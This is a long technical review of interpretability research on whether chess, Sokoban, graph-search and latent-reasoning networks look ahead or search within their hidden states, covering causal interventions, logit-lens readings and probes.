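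At layer 10, replacing the state of the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered one and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55. In the example, this means that changing what the network represents at h4, while leaving the knight's squares alone, removes much of the knight move's probability.

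Jenner and colleagues found an attention head that carries the information from h4 to g6. This head, head 12 in layer 12, often attends from the square where the first move lands to the square where the third move lands. Zeroing this one attention weight, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect.

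Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers identified 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles with longer lines, they blocked the relevant piece's heads from attending to the square where the third move lands, except for the link back to the piece's starting square. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect.

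A trained probe that compares the states of pairs of squares identified the square where the third move lands with 92 percent accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead. The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, though, and the researchers aren't sure why. Most effects were also weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, so part of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices.

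### One line of play and several

Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth. How much the fifth move mattered depended strongly on which moves in the line shared a landing square. The seventh move had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of Leela's lookahead. Head 12 in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves when their squares formed the same kinds of pattern as in shorter lines. The network therefore seems to have learned a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each depth.

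To search, the network would have to follow at least two first moves to their consequences and choose between them based on both results. But it could instead recognize the knight sacrifice from the arrangement of pieces and then check that it leads to mate. However long that line is, checking it requires no information about where any other first move leads. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles with a single winning line that Leela already preferred, so their experiments could not have shown a comparison between lines.

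Cruz found 609 puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30 percent probability to each of two first moves and was confident about how play would continue after either. Replacing Leela's internal state for the square where one line's third move lands often raised the odds of the other line's first move. Leela's representation of a later move in one line can therefore affect its choice between the two first moves.

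Part of this effect is automatic, because probabilities sum to one and lowering the probability of one move raises the others. The result is still interesting, because if the logit of each first move depends on where that move leads, and softmax then compares the logits, the network comes close to searching over two options. But the evidence is thin, since the effects were small and varied between types of puzzle, and the groups for which Cruz shows results contain 36 to 111 puzzles. Cruz also says that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned to associate certain third-move squares with certain first moves might respond in the same way.

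### The logit lens on the same network

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to Leela, the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They had to adapt the lens because Leela normalises the running total after every addition. They set the outputs of all later attention steps and MLPs to zero, kept the later normalisations, and passed the states of all 64 squares through the policy head.

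Since the network discards illegal moves, even random hidden states would yield legal ones. Move quality is a better test, so the researchers ran 400 chess games between each pair of readings, with each reading always playing its most probable move. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent. The researchers also ran the readings as bots on Lichess, against other bots only.

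| Lens reading after | Tournament rating | Lichess rating (rapid games) |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

In the tournament, playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, then by only 124 points over the next six layers and by 1,151 over the last three. Play from the middle layers is poor, but far better than play from the input alone.

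The move distributions do not converge smoothly on the final one. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the full network's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Across 10,000 positions, the typical value was negative in early layers and stayed low until around layer 12, when it rose sharply. The entropy of the distributions changed little with depth. The network therefore seems to keep reordering the moves rather than gradually sharpening a ranking that was already roughly right, although a small share of positions settled early.

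One puzzle shows this in detail. Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3, and the other two moves in the table lose.

| Probability from the lens, in percent | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g3 | 27 | 19 | 39 | 28 | 49 | 88 |
| Queen to g1 | 23 | 49 | 22 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Rook to h6 | 3 | 9 | 28 | 52 | 10 | 0.2 |

Sandmann and colleagues read the table as a series of chess heuristics of increasing complexity, rather than as a search that tries the queen check, rejects it, tries the rook move and returns to the knight. In their account, the network favours captures in the first layers and checks by layer 9, and the rook move is a positional idea that puts pressure on the file in front of the enemy king.

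Layer 12 may instead represent the rook move as a future move. After the sacrifice and the forced capture, rook to h6 is checkmate, so it is also the third move of the winning line. The lens can only display it as a move to play now. One puzzle is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the ambiguity would affect any attempt to read a plan from the lens, because the policy head cannot show when a move would be played.

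### Correct moves that the last layers drop

The full network solved 88.6 percent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. For some of the puzzles it failed to solve, the lens showed the correct solution at an earlier layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles", and their figures imply about 450 of them.

A middle layer might have found the right move by luck or by a crude rule such as "give check". To find out, the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles, selected with nearly the same filters that Jenner and colleagues used. The results were similar, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe could decode the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for puzzles that Leela solved.

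They also looked at forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was detectable and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single attention weight in layer 12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9 percent of them. At least some of the forgotten solutions therefore came from look-ahead.

In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still in first place after the last attention step, so the final MLP must have displaced it. A sacrifice is involved in 87.3 percent of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play and tested this by adding a vector to the hidden states at layer 13 that reduced the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats. This restored the correct move in 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Leela's tree search gave the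 correct move an average of 93.1 percent of its visits in these positions, so the preference does not come from their training target.

A search drops candidate moves because they score worse. But in 97.0 percent of the cases here, the network's own value head gave the position after the correct move a better chance of winning. The final MLP seems to apply a general heuristic that usually works, without comparing the positions that the two moves lead to. A move that appears in the lens and later disappears is therefore poor evidence of search, even in a network that does look ahead.

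### Readability and look-ahead together

The forum argument works only if search would probably make the middle layers unreadable. Whether look-ahead does this depends on what "readable" means. Leela is the best available test because researchers have applied both the causal experiments and the logit lens to the same trained network.

Leela's middle layers are readable, if "readable" means that the lens gives sensible outputs. At layer 10, where the third move's square has a large causal effect, the moves read out by the lens play at a rating of 1082, which is weak chess but much better than noise. Look-ahead and readable layers can therefore coexist in a network that, unlike the constructed road network, was not built to combine them.

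If "readable" means smooth convergence on the final output, the result is more favourable to the forum argument. Leela's move rankings keep changing until late in the network, whereas GPT-2's top guess often settles gradually in the upper half of its layers. A network that looks ahead might well behave like Leela, but there is no comparison with an equally strong chess network that does not look ahead. Leela's late preference for safe play would also change the rankings whether or not it looks ahead. Four other Leela networks also lose correct solutions in this way, but Sandmann and colleagues did not repeat the causal experiments on them.

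The design of the policy head may explain why look-ahead need not disturb the lens's readings. The lens's probability for a knight move depends only on the knight's starting and destination squares. In the knight sacrifice on g6, the information about the rook is on h4, so it cannot affect that probability until the attention head in layer 12 copies it to g6. The lens can therefore show a reasonable but shallow evaluation of the knight move while the network analyses the rook move on other squares. Playing strength starts to climb steeply at layer 12, which fits this explanation, although many other things change in those layers too. Look-ahead in a language model could similarly take place at other token positions without disturbing the lens's readings.

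Work on other networks suggests that readability depends more on how a model stores information than on whether it plans. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 post, applied a technique similar to the logit lens to Leela Zero, a network that plays Go. It found that the residual connections gave the whole network a preferred set of coordinates, with interpretable channels that persisted from layer to layer. It also traced the network's judgement of ladders to a very small set of components. A ladder is a long chase across the board whose outcome can depend on a distant stone, so judging it correctly seems to call for look-ahead. Finding the responsible components does not by itself show that the network plays out the chase, because it could have learned a shortcut.

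*The Weight of Silence* (2026) tested the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on a language model's ordinary written reasoning about chess. At layer 28, the Jacobian lens recovered the upcoming piece about 94 percent of the time and the logit lens about 0 percent. Anyone who relied on the logit lens there would have concluded that the layer held no information about the next piece.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

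The clearest signs of something like search come from a recurrent network, not a transformer. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent's network runs through its three layers three times before each action, using the same weights each time.

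The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They trained similar probes for the agent's own route. Both kinds worked well at all three layers, and together their predictions usually traced connected paths from boxes to targets.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution. They added the probes' vectors to the hidden states to steer the plan away from the short route and onto the start of the long one. The agent completed the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of trials, depending on the layer, when the vectors concerned its own path, and in 56 to 81 percent when they concerned a box's path. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in only 4 to 34 percent.

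Bush and colleagues also saw the agent's planned routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search. In some levels, a direct but blocked route appeared first and a longer, workable one replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate, as we would expect if it used the extra computation to improve them.

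The replaced routes suggest that the Sokoban agent evaluates alternatives, although they are selected examples. If it does, a network can search while its plans are linearly decodable at every layer, so linear decodability alone is weak evidence against search. The logit lens argument is narrower because it concerns the model's own output step, not probes trained to find plans. The agent also reuses its layers, which probably makes a repeated search easier to learn than in an ordinary transformer.

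## Transformers trained on graph, list and step-by-step problems

It is hard to tell whether the chess and Sokoban networks compare alternatives, because nobody knows in advance what algorithm a network that plays well should contain. This is easier to study in small transformers trained on artificial problems, because researchers can pick a problem with known solution methods, generate as many examples as they like, and design the examples so that shortcuts fail.

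### Searching a graph in one forward pass

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave transformers a list of one-way connections between numbered points, along with a start and a goal. The transformers had to name the next point on a route to the goal. For example, if the connections are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6, then the answer is 3, because 8 connects to 3 and 4 but only 3 leads to 6. The task is equivalent to finding the next step of a simple proof, where each connection is a rule such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur".

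The researchers measure difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps a network must examine to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. It equals the length of the route to the goal or of the longest competing path, whichever is shorter. In the example both are two steps long, so the lookahead is 2. If the wrong branch stopped after one step, the network could reject it as a dead end without finding the goal.

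Accuracy depended heavily on the training graphs. Randomly generated graphs seldom require a lookahead above 2, and a six-layer network trained on them scored 93 percent at lookahead 4 but only 26 percent at lookahead 5. The same kind of network scored at least 96 percent at every lookahead after training on 883 million examples from a balanced set, in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple heuristics did not help.

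To recover the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed the attention weights one at a time, kept those that affected the answer, and worked out which parts of the input each one depended on. They call the algorithm they found path merging. The hidden state at each point stores the set of points reachable from it. In each layer, a point attends to another at the edge of its set and adds that point's set to its own, so the distance covered can double with every layer.

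Suppose the connections form two routes, 1→2→3→4→5 and 1→6→7→8→9, with start 1 and goal 5. The network has to choose between 2 and 6.

| | Reachable from 2 | Reachable from 6 |
|---|---|---|
| After one merge | 2, 3 | 6, 7 |
| After two merges | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 |
| After three merges | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |

Three merges cover up to four steps, and a fourth would cover up to eight. The goal is now in the set for 2 but not in the set for 6, so the network outputs 2. If a trained network does this, it searches by the definition used here, because it computes where both first moves lead, checks each result against the goal and selects a move. It also stays within the limit that depth places on serial steps.

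For the network trained on the full balanced set, path merging explained 92 to 99 percent of inputs in every test group, compared with at most 5 percent for an untrained network. The researchers counted an input as explained if they could follow the merges for every point on the correct route, which doesn't test whether the network also computed where the wrong branch leads. They note that a network could run the procedure backwards and store, for each point, the points that lead to it. A network that used only the set stored for the goal could pick the right first move without following the wrong branch.

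Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. The share that mastered the training task fell almost to zero as the graphs approached 50 points. On graphs of up to 31 points, networks with 0.9 to 60 million parameters showed no consistent relation between size and the amount of training they needed. When the networks could write out intermediate steps, a few layers were enough for each step, but larger graphs were still difficult. Sixty million parameters is tiny by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might acquire the ability.

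*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains why some transformers learn heuristics instead. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which points are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across, so three layers can handle 27 steps. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the network towards the full algorithm, while training on larger graphs pushes it towards a heuristic based on how many connections each point has. The networks trained by Saparov and colleagues probably failed for a different reason. A route through 50 points has at most 49 steps, and eight layers of path merging could cover far more, so these networks seem to have had enough layers for the algorithm but failed to learn it.

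These results weaken the claim that transformers cannot search within a forward pass. They also give the forum commenter some support, independent of the logit lens, because the networks learned to search reliably only when the training data made shortcuts useless, and ordinary text has many shortcuts that work.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

A year earlier, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, analyzed a six-layer network that finds paths in trees. The network received the connections of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, along with the root and a goal at the end of a branch, and had to write the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the exact path for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

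The network works backwards from the goal. If the path is 1→4→7→9→12, with 12 as the goal, the first layer copies 12 to the final token position and attaches the name of each node's parent to that node. The attention head in layer 2 then looks up the parent of 12 and writes 9 at the final position. Layer 3 looks up the parent of 9, which is 7, layer 4 finds node 4, and layer 5 finds node 1. The final position then holds the whole chain, so the network can identify 4 as the node after 1. With six layers, the network can trace back five connections.

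Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping parts of the computation between trees. If layer 3 only supplies the node two steps above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. Such swaps preserved close to 100 percent of the network's performance on paths of up to five connections.

For longer paths, the network also climbs the tree in the same way from several other nodes at once. It stores the resulting path segments at token positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them at the final position. Replacing the states at these positions with states from another tree had no effect for paths of up to four connections but a large effect for paths of more than five.

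The main algorithm doesn't compare alternatives, even though finding a path looks like a search problem. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so the climb from the goal never reaches a fork. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) makes the same point about theoretical work on trees, which largely doesn't require genuine search. Training didn't force the network to start at the goal, but the network learned to work in that direction, where it didn't have to choose between branches.

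The network's fallback is closer to search. When the climb might not reach far enough, the last two layers raise the scores of nodes directly below the current one that lead to further nodes, and lower the scores of dead ends. This is a crude way to evaluate several options, because it considers whether each one leads further but not whether it leads to the goal.

### Choosing from a remembered list

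A small experiment on an AI forum asked whether general language models can compare options without writing anything down. It used two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each option consisted of a position number and a shuffled list of digits, and its value was the digit at that position, counting from zero. For example:

| Option | Position | Digits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
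| A | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 |

The models had to name the option with the highest value, here C. In one condition they could write out their reasoning first. In another they read the instructions, then the list, and had to answer with a single letter. In the hardest condition the list came before the instructions, so the models had almost no information about which values to compute while reading it. They had only the last few token positions in which to retrieve and compare the values.

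Both models did much better when they could write out their reasoning. When they could not, GPT-3.5-turbo failed at the task whether the instructions came first or last, and GPT-4-turbo had some success only when they came first.

The difference plausibly has a mechanical cause. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so when the instructions come first, it can use one learned procedure to evaluate each option where that option appears. To evaluate three options in parallel at a single position, it would need three copies of the procedure in its weights.

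But GPT-4-turbo had nearly as much trouble computing the value of a single option from memory, so its failure may come mainly from looking up the digit rather than comparing the options. The author ran the experiment and wrote it up in a day, barely tuned the prompts, and says it doesn't provide much evidence. The experiment also measured only the models' answers, which cannot show how the models reached them, and did not cover models released since.

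### Hidden states fed back as input

A model that writes out its reasoning has to commit to one token at a time. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this restriction with a method called Coconut. It feeds the final hidden state of one forward pass, called a continuous thought, back in as the input vector at the next position, without choosing a token in between. Six thoughts take six forward passes, so a search across them could be much longer than one inside a single pass, and the model would not write any of it down.

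Coconut first trains GPT-2 on written solutions, then replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts, one stage at a time. In the main test, ProsQA, the model reads statements such as "Every zumpus is a jompus" and must say which of two invented categories someone belongs to. The statements form a graph with many misleading branches. Coconut answered 97.0 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 77.5 percent for a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning.

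Hao and colleagues examined what a thought contained by making the model return to words after one or two thoughts and measuring the probability of each category it might name first. In one example, someone called Alex belonged directly to four categories. After one thought, the most probable category was "lempus", one of the four, at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which is reached through another of the four. Hao and colleagues treat the probabilities as estimates of how promising each branch is. They conclude that the model performs something like breadth-first search, which examines everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on.

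This reverses the forum argument by treating readable intermediate states as evidence for search. The ProsQA figures, however, are the model's ordinary output after it switched back to words. The paper decodes a thought directly only for a maths problem, where the tokens matched intermediate values of the calculation. The argument for search is also about as weak as the forum's argument against it. A model with no information about which of four categories came next would give each a probability of about 0.25, so a top probability of 0.33 does not show that the model had searched beyond any of them.

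A transformer could, in principle, run a breadth-first search in its hidden states. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes a theoretical design in which, for example, the second thought is the average of the embeddings of all points reachable in two steps. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If four points were reachable and the embeddings were orthogonal unit vectors, the lens would therefore show all four branches at once, each with a logit of 0.25, and every other point would have a logit of zero.

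Whether Coconut does this is another matter, and the comparisons in the original paper already raise a doubt.

| Version of Coconut | ProsQA accuracy, percent | School maths accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| A fixed "pause" token instead of each thought | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Same training stages, no thoughts | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Thoughts, but no training stages | 76.1 | 14.4 |

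A pause token is the same every time, so unlike a thought, it cannot carry a set of candidates into the next pass. Yet a model using pause tokens did almost as well as one using thoughts on ProsQA, the task that supposedly needs search. Nearly all of the gain on ProsQA came from the staged training, and the thoughts made a substantial difference only in mathematics.

### Taking the thoughts away

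Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, trained GPT-2 and three newer small models with Coconut, then removed the thoughts and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2's stayed at 99.0 percent. When they applied the output step to the thoughts, the final answer dominated from the beginning. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next step dominated at first and the final answer dominated only at the end. They conclude that Coconut finds the answer in a single forward pass and then copies it through the thoughts.

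Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* by adding noise to the last thought. The noise was far larger than the thought itself, yet a version of Coconut based on Llama 3.2 scored 99.4 percent on ProsQA with or without it. Adding noise to written reasoning in the same way reduced accuracy to almost zero.

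So the thoughts do not carry out a search on ProsQA, but it is still unclear how GPT-2 picks the right category with 99 percent accuracy in a single forward pass. It might merge paths as Saparov's networks do, or trace back from the two candidate answers. Cui and colleagues suspect that it exploits surface cues in the repetitive statements. Removing the thoughts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

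Models that learned with thoughts from the start behave differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA.

| Number of layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with thoughts, percent | 94.5 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| Accuracy without, percent | 13.8 | 16.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |

These networks depend on their thoughts, and the output step shows probability spread over the correct next step and other possible steps. This is the best case for Hao and colleagues' interpretation, and it shows that a network can be readable while it keeps several branches open. However, if the simplified task still offers two answers, guessing would score 50 percent, so the score of 13.8 in the last row suggests that removing the thoughts also disrupts the network in other ways.

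Width mattered more than depth for these networks, as expected if a single vector has to hold many branches. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), which studies how training produces such mixed states, reports the same pattern. Doubling the width from 384 to 768 raised accuracy from 62.0 to 98.8 percent, while increasing the depth from 2 layers to 12 lowered it from 98.8 to 67.4 percent.

Mathematics is a fairer test of the fine-tuned models because their thoughts affect the answer there. Cui and colleagues adjusted Coconut's training so that the model could return to words after any number of thoughts. At each point they sampled 100 continuations and counted the distinct next steps. They found an average of 18.75 after one thought, compared with 3.68 after one written step. The number rose to 20.38 after two thoughts and fell to 15.84 after five. They argue that the model drops some possibilities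 along the way, whereas a breadth-first search would keep accumulating them.

The model was not good at choosing among what remained. After five thoughts, the right answer appeared among the 100 samples for 69 percent of problems, against 44 percent after five written steps. But the most common answer was right for only 39 percent, slightly worse than with written reasoning. The variety could also come from a vague state that makes many continuations about equally likely, which requires no stored list of candidates. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025), however, offers some evidence that thoughts can hold several reasoning chains at once. With a different training method, thoughts on maths problems supported three to four chains on average. The paper does not show that the model evaluates where each chain leads.

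Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also gave mixtures of token embeddings to models that had no special training for them. Under the logit lens, the mixtures soon looked the same as single tokens, which the researchers interpret as a collapse onto one option. But in the 32-billion-parameter model they tested, the mixtures had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about as varied as an even choice among 1.2 tokens, so there was little mixing to collapse.

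### A calculation with known intermediate values

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) chose a task with a single correct sequence of steps. The model receives a list of numbers and repeatedly multiplies its running value by the next number, adds one and keeps the remainder after division by 50. From 6, 9 and 4 it should compute 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, and then 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. Liang and Pan studied a three-layer transformer trained with CODI, a method that gives the model six thoughts and trains its hidden state before the answer to match that of a model that writes out its steps.

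On problems like this one, the logit lens showed the intermediate value (5 in the example) at all six thoughts, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. To test which positions the answer depended on, the researchers altered the second number and then restored hidden states from the unaltered run, one position at a time. Restoring the state just before the first thought recovered every answer. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80 percent, and restoring the second in the earlier layers recovered about 70 percent. Restoring the later thoughts recovered none. The last number went straight to the answer position without passing through the thoughts, and the model combined it there with the intermediate value.

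The model therefore computes the steps in order, but the lens makes the six thoughts look more alike than they are. The intermediate value stays readable at the end of the sequence, even after the computation no longer depends on it there.

With four or more multiplications, the lens showed only the last one or two intermediate values, even in problems with 31 steps. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped and the lens no longer showed even these values. Their explanation is that many multiplications permanently lose information when the divisor is 50. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50, for example, leaves one of only five remainders (0, 10, 20, 30 or 40), so ten different running values lead to each result. About 59 percent of the multipliers from 1 to 49 lose information because they share a factor with 50. A model can therefore often get the answer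 from the last few numbers and a rough summary of the rest. With 41, no step loses information, so every number affects the answer.

If a step is missing from the lens readings, the model may therefore have skipped it because the problem allowed it. The task doesn't involve search, since it has no alternatives to choose between, but skipped steps could also mislead anyone who looks for search by listing the stages it should have.

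### Readable states that no longer work

Some transformers, such as Huginn, run the same layers repeatedly. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained small ones to follow chains of relations, such as "mother of" and then "employer of", from a starting entity to a final one. The training problems had at most 11 relations.

One design kept the current entity at a fixed position near the end of the input. The logit lens read it correctly on every pass, even in problems slightly longer than those in training. To check that the network used the state at that position, the researchers replaced it with the state from another problem. The network then applied the original problem's next relation to the other problem's entity. Such full agreement between a lens reading and an intervention is rare in this field.

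In the second design, each entity appeared at the position of the relation that produced it, and the next position read it from there. The researchers copied the state for one early entity to a later position and measured how strongly the network then produced the right next entity. The score was 0.650 with a newly computed state but 0.038 after the state had gone through further passes, although the lens still identified the entity correctly 96.9 percent of the time.

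The difference between a fresh and an old state lay mostly along one direction. Adding that direction to the old state restored the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from a fresh one reduced the score to 0.031. The network evidently stores a kind of "ready for use" mark next to the entity, which the lens's top token does not reveal. A network that searched could mark a candidate as rejected in the same way. The lens would still show the candidate, so an observer could not tell that the network had rejected it.

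### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

The proof that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent is easiest to follow in a small example. Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the value that goes with 3. The rule is to double, so the answer is 6. Gradient descent finds it by starting with a multiplier w of zero and repeatedly applying

w_new = w + η · Σ (y_i − w · x_i) · x_i

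where η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1 and a prediction of 3. Since w started at zero, the same prediction also equals

η · Σ y_i · (x_i · x_query)

An attention head without softmax can compute the prediction that linear regression gives after one step of gradient descent from zero weights. It compares the new input with each earlier x_i and adds up the y_i in proportion. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), then trained small attention-only networks on linear regression problems. The networks made nearly the same predictions as gradient descent, and in simple cases their weights matched the construction. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss.

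Others have disputed the extent of this. *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions at successive layers with several procedures and found that an iterative form of Newton's method matched them better than gradient descent did. In the example, gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the answer.

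| Step | Prediction by gradient descent | Prediction by Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

The first two steps are identical, so a shallow network that matches one procedure may match the other equally well.

In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected more broadly that the theoretical constructions make assumptions that real language models don't meet. They also found that changing the order of the examples affected LLaMA-7B differently from gradient descent. The evidence that transformers learn in context by gradient descent is therefore good for small networks trained on regression but poor for language models trained on text.

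Even where the claim holds, this is optimisation without search. The current multiplier's errors on the examples determine which way to change it, and nothing evaluates a second multiplier. A search might try the multipliers 1, 2 and 3, compute their squared errors of 5, 0 and 5, and select 2.
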